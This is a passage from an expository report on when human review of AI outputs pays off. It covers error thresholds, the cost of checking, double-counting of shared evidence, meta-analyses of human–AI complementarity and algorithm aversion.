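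"Use neither" means ordering another test, asking a second expert or postponing the decision. If the decision can't wait, the option with the fewest errors is still the best available, but nobody should claim that it meets the standard. In the trial on written kidney cases, for example, if the standard had been a maximum error rate of 25%, only GPT-5 working alone would have met it, and doctors would have fallen short with or without the model.

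### How accurate an AI for nurses would have to be

One can also start from the standard and work back to the accuracy that the AI needs. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, did this with a simulation. A simulated nurse follows the AI with a probability that rises with the AI's accuracy and the complexity of the task, and is generally lower for experienced nurses. In the main version a decision is wrong only if the AI is wrong and the nurse follows it. These are the minimum AI accuracies at the two extremes:

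| | Errors below 5% | Errors below 10% | Errors below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nurse, complex task | 94.9% | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| Nurse with 10 years' experience, simple task | 90.9% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

Without review, the AI would need to be 95%, 90% and 80% accurate, so review by the new nurses lowers the required accuracy by at most about two percentage points. When the AI is 89.4% accurate, the nurses follow about 94% of its recommendations, which means they catch only about 6% of its errors.

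These figures are very weak evidence about real nurses. Tajima estimated how reliance changes with accuracy from three experiments, in which 3,502 lay people from an online labour market predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, but assumed the effects of experience and complexity. Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative and puts more weight on their order than on their values. The confidence interval for the 89.4% figure is narrow (87.7% to 89.8%), mostly because a low error target can only be met by a highly accurate AI when nurses follow nearly all its recommendations.

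The main version also assumes that a nurse who overrides the AI is always right. Tajima dropped this assumption in a second version, which changed the results most for experienced nurses on simple tasks, who override most often. If those nurses are right 80% of the time on their own, 8.6% of decisions are wrong even with a perfect AI. If they are right 70% of the time, no AI can bring the error rate below 10%. The weaker reviewer's 3% wrong-change rate also limits how low the error rate can go.

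### When checking costs more than it saves

The discussion so far has treated review as free, but experts' time is expensive, and some errors are cheap to fix later. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a working paper by an independent researcher, calculates how much checking is worthwhile. It uses a model of search that the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

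In a model where someone checks an AI-written draft, finding an error, if there is one, takes κ (kappa) minutes on average, and the chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same however long the search has lasted. With κ = 5, the checker finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. An error that the checker finds takes *R* minutes to repair. A missed error takes up *c* minutes later, often of somebody else's time.

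Another minute of checking is worthwhile if the chance of finding an error in it, multiplied by the saving *c* − *R*, comes to more than one minute. That chance is the probability that the draft contains an error which the checker would not yet have found, divided by κ. The checker should therefore stop once this probability has fallen to

*q*† = κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 and a missed error costs 600, or ten hours. The threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. If the AI's error rate is below that to begin with, even the first minute of checking isn't worth it. If it is higher, the best checking time is κ × ln(*q* ÷ *q*†), where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives:

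| AI error rate | Minutes of checking | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

At first, a better AI saves time without reducing errors in the final draft, because the checker checks less. Each tenfold fall in the AI's error rate saves about 11.5 minutes per draft. Final quality improves only once the AI is so good that checking stops altogether. The checker's catch rate falls from 96% when the AI's error rate is 20% to 58% when it is 2%, but in this model the fall reflects the best use of the checker's time rather than carelessness.

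Making errors easier to find improves quality. If links to sources cut κ from 5 minutes to 2, the threshold falls to 0.34%. With an AI error rate of 10%, the best checking time then drops from 12.3 minutes to 6.8, and the share of drafts that go out wrong from 0.85% to 0.34%.

Meeting a required standard can take more checking than cost alone would justify. If at most 0.5% of drafts may be wrong and the AI errs on 10%, the checker needs 15 minutes per draft instead of 12.3. If the AI errs on only 0.7%, cost alone would justify no checking, but meeting the standard would take about 1.7 minutes per draft.

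### The cost of trusting the AI too much

The checking time that seems best depends on how often the checker believes the AI errs. If the AI errs on 20% of drafts but the checker believes it errs on 2%, they spend 4.3 minutes on each draft instead of 15.8, and 8.5% of drafts go out with errors instead of 0.85%. Including repairs, the shorter check saves about 12 minutes per draft now but adds about 46 minutes later, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. An organisation that measured only working time would record the shorter check as a gain.

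Lijo's general formula for the loss is κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*), where *m* is the factor by which the checker underestimates the AI's error rate. It holds as long as the checker still does some checking. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes per draft, so a checker who is unsure does better to assume that the AI is worse than it seems.

In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalyses, management consultants using GPT-4 worked faster but made more errors on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and 84.5% were right, while those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and 60% were right. GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4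 too much, or they may have cared little about errors in an experiment, and the published data aren't enough to tell which.

Lijo directly tested the effect of false beliefs about the error rate, but on an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial briefs with nine figures each, under instructions that set a price for every check and every missed error. At those prices, a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When the true rate was 30% and the reviewer was given that rate, no wrong figure got through. When it was told the rate was 3% instead, it made no checks in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure.

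The reviewer's checking was also less gradual than the model predicts. In 96% of the reviews where it knew the true rate, it checked either everything or nothing. The reviewer was a single AI model following costs written into its prompt, so the results don't show how people would behave.

### How many clean audits before checking can stop

Before it stops checking, an organisation needs evidence that the AI's error rate is below *q*†. If it thoroughly audits about 3 ÷ *q*† drafts and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident of this. For a threshold of 0.85%, that means 352 clean drafts, because an AI with an error rate of exactly 0.85% would produce that many in a row only 5% of the time. A threshold of 5% needs 59 clean drafts, and one of 0.1% needs nearly 3,000.

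Many AIs that are good enough would fail this test. An AI with half the permitted error rate has only a 22% chance of producing 352 clean drafts. If one of the audited drafts contains an error, the organisation needs about 560 audits in total to reach the same confidence. The drafts must also come from the kind of work that the organisation will stop checking. An update to the AI is a good reason to start counting again.

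In Lijo's own experiment, the model wrote 140 briefs with no errors of its own. If the briefs are independent, the model's error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. That is under the 4.5% break-even rate, so the full check was not worth doing.

### Where the checking model fails

The model assumes that a draft has at most one important error, that the chance of finding it stays constant during the search, and that every repair is sound. It also assumes that the checker sets aside a fixed time and minimises total cost, including the cost to other people.

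The exact figures depend on the assumption that the chance of finding an error is constant. If obvious errors turn up quickly and subtle ones slowly, checking time no longer follows the logarithm, and the share of drafts that go out wrong no longer stays fixed. The result also changes a little if the checker stops at the first error. Then 0.60% of drafts go out wrong when the AI errs on 30% of them and 0.84% when it errs on 2%, so a better AI leads to slightly more errors in the final work. But Lijo proves that overtrust never leads to more checking or fewer errors, however the chance of finding errors changes over time.

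A more serious omission from the calculation is that checkers can spoil correct drafts. The weaker reviewer from the earlier examples would need about 4.6 minutes to catch 60% of errors. If each draft they spoil also loses 600 minutes, their checking saves time only when the AI's error rate is above about 6%, instead of 0.85%. Most of that increase comes from the spoiled drafts, and very little from the time spent checking.

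A worker who notices an AI error may still fail to fix it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) therefore treats noticing and fixing as separate steps. A worker who notices an error redoes the task, so the catch rate, meaning the share of AI errors that get corrected, is the share the worker notices multiplied by the worker's own success rate. In one of the paper's examples, the AI succeeds on 65% of tasks and the worker on 75%. Checking the AI's work then beats doing the task by hand only if the worker notices more than 38% of the AI's errors.

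The assumption about costs is perhaps the least realistic, because reviewers seldom bear the losses from errors they miss. If a missed error loses the organisation 600 minutes but the reviewer only 60, the reviewer's own threshold is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. A reviewer who thinks only of their own time would not check an AI that gets one draft in ten wrong. Huang and colleagues show that workers who weigh only their own costs can switch abruptly between working by hand, using the AI with checks and using it without. A small improvement in the AI can cause this switch, so a better AI can lower the quality of some people's work even if they are perfectly rational.

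### Review time on professional work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, applied a simpler version of this accounting to professional work. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a presentation. On a subset of 220 tasks, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. The paper supposes that an expert asks the model for a draft, reviews it and redoes the whole task if the draft isn't good enough:

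expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

The win rate is how often other experts preferred the model's work to a human expert's. For GPT-5, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which makes the process 1.12 times as fast as working unaided. The expert can also ask for new drafts until one is good enough. The speeds relative to an unaided expert were:

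| Model | Win rate | Model alone, no review | One draft, then redo | Repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o produced drafts 327 times as fast as an expert, but using them slowed the expert down because reviewing the bad drafts took more time than the good ones saved. By this formula, a model has to win at least 27% of the time before reviewing its drafts saves any time.

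The calculation may underestimate the models' usefulness. A draft can be worse than an expert's and still be usable, and other experts judged only about 29% of the GPT-5 drafts that lost to an expert's to be bad or catastrophic. If experts redid only those, about 18% of all tasks, the process would be roughly 2.2 times as fast as working unaided. Lijo gives limits of 1.12 and 3.56 for the speedup, depending on how much work a failed draft needs.

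The calculation is too generous in another respect, because it assumes that the expert always recognises a bad draft. About 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts, or nearly 2% of all its drafts, were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the losses from such mistakes. With one draft per task, the process saves 44 minutes on average. If review missed every catastrophic draft and each led to an average loss of about 40 hours, that saving would disappear.

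Newer models score much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of comparisons with experts and worked more than 11 times as fast as they did. *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. If review time stays the same and ties count as good enough, the 2025 formula gives a speed of about 1.5× for GPT-5.2 and between 1.9× and 2.4× for GPT-5.5, depending on whether GPT-5.5 takes as long as GPT-5.2 or almost no time. These are rough estimates because nobody has timed experts reviewing the newer models' work.

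Even a perfect and instant model could not make this process more than 3.7 times as fast, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each draft. To save more time, experts would have to review faster or leave some drafts unreviewed.

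## What the reviewer adds as the AI improves

The formulas for review treated the catch rate and the wrong-change rate as fixed, but both can change when the AI improves. A better AI leaves fewer errors to catch, and the remaining errors may be ones the reviewer would make too. How much a reviewer can still add depends on what they know that the AI doesn't take into account and how well they combine the AI's answer with their own.

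### Two flags can be worth far more than one

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor flags 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. An AI has the same two rates but uses different evidence. The doctor examines the patient, while the AI compares laboratory results with past records. Among a million people, the AI flags 700 who are ill and 9,990 who are healthy, so a person it flags has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. The same is true of a person the doctor flags. But the doctor and the AI both flag 490 of the ill and only about 100 of the healthy, so a person flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being ill.

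Suppose doctors should treat only patients who are more likely than not to be ill. Neither flag then justifies treatment by itself, so each is useless alone, but the two together are very useful. Testing the AI alone could not have shown this.

The chance rises to 83.1% only if the two flags are independent. If the doctor and the AI rely on the same blood test and always flag the same people, the second flag adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the second flag for independent confirmation will still believe the chance is 83.1%.

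### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues model this mistake. A reviewer has to estimate some quantity, such as how long a patient will stay in hospital. The reviewer and the AI each have some of many independent, equally good clues, and they make separate estimates by averaging their own. The *precision* of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error, and it rises in proportion to the number of clues. Information overlap, written λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's clues that the reviewer also has.

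Suppose the reviewer and the AI have six clues each and share four of them, so the overlap is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Assume that six clues together have a precision of 1, and that the prior, meaning what everyone knew beforehand, does too. The expected squared error is 1 without any clues and 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5, with six, so the reviewer and the AI are equally accurate.

Between them they have eight different clues. A reviewer who forgets about the overlap treats the AI's estimate as if it came from six new ones, so the four shared clues count twice and the other four count once. This mistake is called *correlation neglect*, and Agarwal and colleagues found signs of it in an experiment with radiologists. If *P*, *H* and *A* are the precisions of the prior, the human and the AI, and *T* is their sum, then

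expected squared error = 1/*T* + 2λ*A*/*T*²

The first term is the reviewer's error if the two sources really were separate, and the second is the error added by their overlap. The table applies the formula to three AIs, each with an overlap of two thirds. Its last column gives the error of an ideal reviewer, who knows the size of the overlap and discounts the AI's estimate accordingly.

| AI's clues | Of these, known to the reviewer | Reviewer alone | AI alone | Reviewer who double counts | Ideal reviewer |
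|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.449 | 0.400 |

The AI with three clues makes the double-counting reviewer slightly less accurate. Its one new clue could have reduced the error by 0.017, but double counting adds 0.024. With six clues, the AI adds enough new evidence to outweigh the double counting, and the pair does better than either alone. With nine clues, the AI has all the reviewer's clues and more, so a reviewer who mixes in their own estimate makes the result worse.

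An ideal reviewer, who uses information perfectly, can always ignore the AI's estimate or copy it, so showing them the estimate and giving them the final say can't make the decision worse. When the AI already has all the reviewer's clues, the ideal reviewer matches its estimate. In this model, therefore, the only reason to replace a reviewer with the AI is that the reviewer misuses its advice. The model ignores the reviewer's time, which would be a reason to leave out even an ideal reviewer who has nothing to add.

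The ideal reviewer sees only the AI's overall estimate. If the AI with six clues listed each clue separately, the reviewer could use each of the eight different clues once, and the error would fall from 0.455 to 0.429. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend interfaces that separate new evidence from what the reviewer already has. They also suggest training AIs to predict what people miss.

### When the pair is best

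Amin and colleagues derive two thresholds for a reviewer who double counts. The *augmentation threshold* is the AI precision above which the reviewer does better with the AI than without it:

*A* > (*P* + *H*)(2λ − 1)

If the overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative and even a very weak AI helps, because most of its evidence is new to the reviewer. The *automation threshold* is the AI precision above which the AI alone does better than the reviewer with AI:

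*A* > [*H* − 2λ*P* + √((*H* − 2λ*P*)² + 8λ*H*(*P* + *H*))] ÷ 4λ

When prior and human precision are both 1 and the overlap is 0.67, the augmentation threshold is 2 × 0.34, or 0.68, and the automation threshold is about 1.10. If the AI's precision is below 0.68, its help does harm and the reviewer should work alone. Between 0.68 and 1.10, the reviewer and the AI do best together. Above 1.10, which is about 10% higher than the reviewer's precision, the AI should decide alone.

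Other overlaps give different patterns:

| Information overlap | Reviewer alone is best | Reviewer with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | AI precision below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

When the overlap is above ½ + *H* ÷ 2(*P* + *H*), which is 0.75 in the example, the pair is never the best choice, and the decision should pass straight from the human to the AI when the AI becomes the better of the two. This cut-off is higher for better reviewers. If the reviewer has a precision of 3 and the overlap is 0.67, the pair is the best choice for any AI precision between 1.36 and 3.68, a much wider range than for the reviewer with a precision of 1.

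The overlap between the AI's clues and the reviewer's doesn't necessarily rise as the AI improves. If a better AI draws more clues from the same pool, the proportion already familiar to the reviewer stays about the same, and so does λ. But λ can change when the pool does. Giving a hospital's AI access to the doctors' notes will probably raise the overlap, while adding a new kind of scan that only the AI reads will lower it.

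An AI may never improve enough that it should decide alone, because it can't use more evidence than it can get. At an overlap of 0.45, it should decide alone only once its precision reaches 1.55. If all the evidence it can get amounts to only 1.4, pairing it with a reviewer remains the best option however good the software becomes. Amin and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better.

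The thresholds are also hard to apply. They concern numerical estimates rather than yes-or-no answers, and they assume the reviewer makes one particular mistake. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real work to future research. An organisation can use the model to see which facts matter, but not to find its own threshold.

### How far apart the two can be in accuracy

It is easier to measure how closely people's answers correlate with machines'. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured this with the distorted photographs that Li and Steyvers later reused. The study used 145 human participants and five image classifiers, with each classifier trained to four different degrees on the distorted images. A computer combined the answers and confidence of two people, two machines, or one person and one machine.

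The correlation between a person and a machine was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines, so a second opinion was more independent when it came from the other kind of judge. Combining a person with a machine could beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines, sometimes even when one was clearly less accurate than the other.

But the accuracy gap could only be so large. The paper's formula, with typical correlations from the experiment, gives rough limits. For a person who labels 80% of the pictures correctly, a machine is a better partner than a second person only if it is right on more than about 63%. That person is a better partner for the machine than a second machine only if the machine is right on less than about 96%. If people's and machines' answers were completely uncorrelated, the range would be wider but still limited.

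Real reviewers will probably stop adding anything at a smaller accuracy gap than these limits suggest, because they use the AI's advice less well than the computer that combined the answers here. It knew how reliable each party was, and no person saw a machine's answer. The percentages also apply only to naming objects from a list of 16 with image classifiers that are now old. Even so, an organisation whose AI has become far more accurate than its experts may get more from a second, different AI than from a human reviewer.

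### No rule is safe without records

A simple rule, such as following whichever party is more confident, does not reliably avoid these difficulties. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning two stated probabilities into a yes or a no does worse than the less accurate party in some situations, even if both parties are perfectly calibrated. The only exceptions are rules that essentially always follow the same party.

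A small invented example shows how this can happen. A reviewer and an AI each state the probability that a patient is ill:

| Patients | Reviewer's probability | AI's probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | ill |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | healthy |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | healthy |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | ill |

The reviewer and the AI are both calibrated. The reviewer gives 30 patients a 90% chance of being ill, and 27 of them are, and gives the other five a 40% chance, and two of them are. The AI has the same totals. Each alone would decide 30 of the 35 cases correctly. Following whichever is more confident gets only 27 right, because the more confident one is wrong every time they disagree. Averaging the two probabilities gets the same 27 right.

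Past records would solve the problem by showing that the patients on whom the reviewer and the AI disagree are healthy. A rule based on this would get 33 right. The answer depends on how often each party is right when they disagree, which cannot be learned from either party's own confidence. If the reviewer and the AI were independent, one could also work out the answer from each party's separate accuracy, as in the rule for a single case. Peng and colleagues think we cannot generally assume that a human and an algorithm are independent, so they favour collecting records.

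The theorem has one exception, for a party who is completely certain. A calibrated reviewer who is 100% sure is always right, so they can safely override the AI whatever its answer. Lower confidence is not enough, because a reviewer who is right on 95% of the cases where they feel 95% sure may be right far less often on those where the AI disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party decide and the other correct only obvious mistakes, much as in the broken-leg example.

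The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that a sensible rule will usually fail. Kerrigan and colleagues got good results from such a rule, but they had records of how people erred, which the theorem assumes are missing.

### Testing whether the expert knows something extra

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) show how to use records to test whether experts have information that the algorithm lacks. They first group cases so that no algorithm the organisation could feasibly use can do much to predict which cases within a group will turn out differently. They then check whether the expert's predictions are related to the outcomes within the group. If they are, the expert is contributing something that the algorithms can't extract from the data.

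Suppose an algorithm cannot distinguish between 200 patients, 60 of whom (30%) develop a complication. A doctor had called 80 of them high-risk, and 40 of those (50%) had the complication, compared with 20 of the 120 (17%) the doctor had called low-risk. The doctor has therefore identified a difference in risk that the algorithm could not. If treatment is worthwhile above a 40% risk, the algorithm would recommend treating none of the 200, and the doctor would be right to override it for the 80 high-risk patients. If the complication rate had been 30% in both groups, the doctor's opinion would not have helped with these patients, even if the doctor were accurate on patients in general.

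The test result depends on which algorithms the organisation counts as feasible. If it considers every possible way of using the data, an expert who passes must have information that isn't in the data. If it considers only simple models, the expert may just be reading the same data better, and a more powerful AI could remove the advantage. An organisation should repeat the test whenever it upgrades its AI or gives it new data. It also needs predictions that experts made before seeing the AI's answer, because predictions made afterwards may partly repeat that answer.

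*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) uses the same idea to take a physician's opinion into account only where that opinion improves on what any feasible algorithm could do. An expert can therefore be worth consulting for some groups of patients but not others.

### What 106 experiments found

Among studies from before the spread of generative AI, the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest test of whether people and AI do better together. It draws 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the human with AI. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

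*Hedges' g* expresses differences in standard deviations, so that studies with different scales can be combined. On average, the human with AI scored 0.64 higher than the human alone, which shows augmentation. The pair did not show complementarity on average, because it scored 0.23 lower than the better of the human and the AI alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The averages conceal large differences. These are the effects compared with the better of the two:

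| Kind of study | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss illustrates the first two rows. Participants did several tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. In recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is still below the AI's 73%, so they should have left the decision to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

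This fits the theory only in broad terms. Reviewers who can't tell their own good answers from their bad ones could cause the losses seen when the AI is better, and so could double counting. But the analysis didn't include information overlap, so it can't show whether overlap was the cause. Some of the loss may also be statistical. If the human and the AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in a small experiment tends to be the one that was lucky, so the pair is compared with a score that is a little too high.

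People and AI may work together better on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, because each can do part of the work. In most decision tasks, the AI gives a complete answer and a human then makes the whole decision again, so one party's effort is largely redundant. The gain of 0.19 on creation tasks could be due to chance because it comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is more certain. Only three experiments assigned fixed parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could also be due to chance.

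Explanations of the AI's answers and displays of its confidence made no significant difference on average. Since confidence can help a computer choose between two answers, as noted earlier, this result suggests that people often fail to use it well.

### What later studies show

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than today's, and few were generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, the human-AI pair outperformed the human alone by an average of 0.53. But the pair still did worse than the better of the human and the AI, by 0.35. That figure comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, since most studies didn't test the AI alone. The loss shrinks to 0.20 without eight unusual experiments, so these results don't show that complementarity has become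 rarer.

The earlier gain of 0.46 when humans were stronger than the AI may not carry over to generative AI. In the new analysis, people with generative AI clearly outperformed people alone when the AI was stronger, but not when the human was. When the human is stronger, complementarity means outperforming the human alone. Dividing the work between the human and the AI was associated with better results, relative to both the human alone and the better of the two. This is a correlation across different experiments, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

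AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an AI from a different developer checked another 30. The second AI agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are reassuring, but the checks were not an independent audit. The analysis also leaves out work that has not been peer-reviewed, so it probably includes few tests of the strongest models of 2026. The kidney diagnosis trial and the used-car experiment, which used GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, had results consistent with the analysis, since the model alone did better than the people who used it.

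In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that such experiments make people look worse than they are. They re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that the typical participant judged 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without learning the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback on outcomes. Without such feedback, people have little chance of learning when to override the AI.

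Conditions with feedback had an average effect of +0.12 compared with the better of the human and the AI, while conditions without feedback had an average effect of −0.17. The difference was larger when people also saw explanations of the AI's answers (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). However, the +0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons, and its plausible range is −0.18 to 0.48. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

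In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow participants from case to case, people learned to agree more with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. That helps, but it can only raise the pair's performance to the AI's level. To do better than the AI, people also have to learn which of its answers to reject. Many jobs offer little chance to learn this because outcomes arrive late or not at all, as with the rejected alerts in the German screening program.

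### Skilled reviewers and the kind of errors the AI makes

Averages over whole experiments also hide differences between reviewers. For *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recruited 58 volunteers from a citizen-science project on Alzheimer's. The volunteers watched videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decided whether the blood was flowing or had stalled. Each judged 40 videos alone, practised with an AI and feedback, then judged 40 more with the AI but no feedback. The simulated AI gave the right answer on exactly 75% of the videos.

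| Participants | Number | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 16 | 51% | 67% |
| Middle performers | 33 | 68% | 74% |
| High performers | 9 | 88% | 88% |

The low performers gained most, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation. The middle group matched the AI on average, but 11 of its 33 members did worse with the AI than without it. The high performers were much more accurate than the AI, which neither helped nor misled them, but there were so few of them that the study could have missed a small effect.

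Inkpen and colleagues also varied which errors the AI made, while keeping its accuracy at 75%. One version was equally good at both kinds of video. Another recognised 95% of the flowing vessels but only 55% of the stalled ones. A third did the reverse, so it missed few stalls but raised many false alarms. The middle performers improved from 70% to 80% with the third version. With each of the other two, they gained only about four points, which could be due to chance. Six of the eight middle performers who used the third version ended up more accurate than the AI, compared with seven of the 25 who used the other two.

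Inkpen and colleagues attribute this to the participants' strengths. Without the AI, participants recognised about three quarters of the flowing vessels but only 57% of the stalled ones, so they could more easily spot a false alarm than a missed stall. An AI that rarely misses stalls makes up for their weakness, and the errors it leaves are mostly false alarms, which they are good at catching.

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully account for the ten-point gain. In 40 videos, this AI reported 28 stalls, 19 real and nine false. If a typical participant had always insisted on their own answer to those 28, they would have corrected about seven false alarms and wrongly rejected about eight correct reports. To gain ten points, the eight participants must have chosen well which reports to reject, or they may have been lucky, since the group was very small. Across all 58 participants,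 the three versions did not differ significantly.

Two equally accurate AIs can differ in how much they help the same reviewer, and testing the AIs alone won't show which one helps more. An organisation that can adjust its AI's balance between false alarms and misses should therefore try several settings with its own experts.

### Is complementarity the right goal?

One objection to these comparisons is that a partnership can be good without beating the AI alone. If the law requires a human decision, or an organisation wants one for ethical or safety reasons, the AI's solo score doesn't matter, and the organisation should ask only whether the human does better with the AI than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues agree that this measure, called augmentation, is suitable in such cases. Most of the evidence on augmentation is favourable, but both of their meta-analyses found that small experiments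 tended to report larger gains over the human alone, which can mean that disappointing results went unpublished.

Accuracy can also be the wrong measure, because a reviewer can reduce total harm while increasing the number of errors. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and two of them are catastrophes, each 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error. A reviewer prevents both catastrophes and three ordinary errors but adds 15 ordinary errors. Errors rise from 20 to 30, so the pair is less accurate than the AI alone. But if an ordinary error counts as one unit of harm, total harm falls from 218 units to 30. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail, where a rare error can be extremely harmful, and suggest measures that weight each error by its severity.

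The reply is that the pair should be scored properly and still compared with the AI alone. Once the score includes the harm from each error, the reviewer in the example does achieve complementarity. Without the comparison, an organisation could keep a reviewer who makes an excellent AI's results worse, and cite the reviewer's improvement over working unaided as proof that the arrangement works. Even where the law requires a human decision, the comparison shows how many more errors result from that requirement, which lawmakers may want to know.

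## Why reviewers override the wrong recommendations

When people review answers from an AI that is more accurate than they are, they tend to reject too many good recommendations and accept too many bad ones. These mistakes have several causes, which can have opposite effects. A reviewer who has just seen the AI fail may trust it too little, while one who hasn't seen it fail for months may barely check it.

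### After a visible error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use its forecasts, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. But *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) points out that people who had seen no results either had no preference or preferred the algorithm. The reluctance therefore seems to have come from seeing the errors rather than from a general dislike of algorithms. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes one proposed explanation, the "perfect automation" schema, in which people expect a machine to be flawless, so each error damages their trust more than it should.

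Reviewers can reasonably trust an AI a little less after an error. If it was right on 90 of the first 100 cases and gets the next one wrong, its accuracy falls from 90% to 89.1%. A single error should change a reviewer's trust substantially only if they have seen few other cases.

Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. Lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person, and in one experiment 88% chose the algorithm's advice over another person's. Sele and Chugunova found a milder preference among 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, who estimated how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Participants knew the algorithm and the human adviser were equally accurate. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate, and 73% when they could adjust it.

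The two sets of findings are compatible. Sele and Chugunova's participants never learned how accurate any estimate had been, so they saw no errors that could put them off. They also chose between two advisers, whereas a reviewer usually weighs the AI's answer against their own. People tend to give advice less weight than their own judgement. Expert reviewers have their own opinions and often see the AI fail, so aversion is probably more common among them than the experiments on appreciation suggest.

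An organisation can try to prevent aversion by telling reviewers in advance how often the AI errs and what its errors look like. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) told freelancers who were about to label blurred pictures that the AI was right 85% of the time and might mislabel pictures that looked easy to a person. Almog did not test whether the warning worked.

### Starting from the AI's answer

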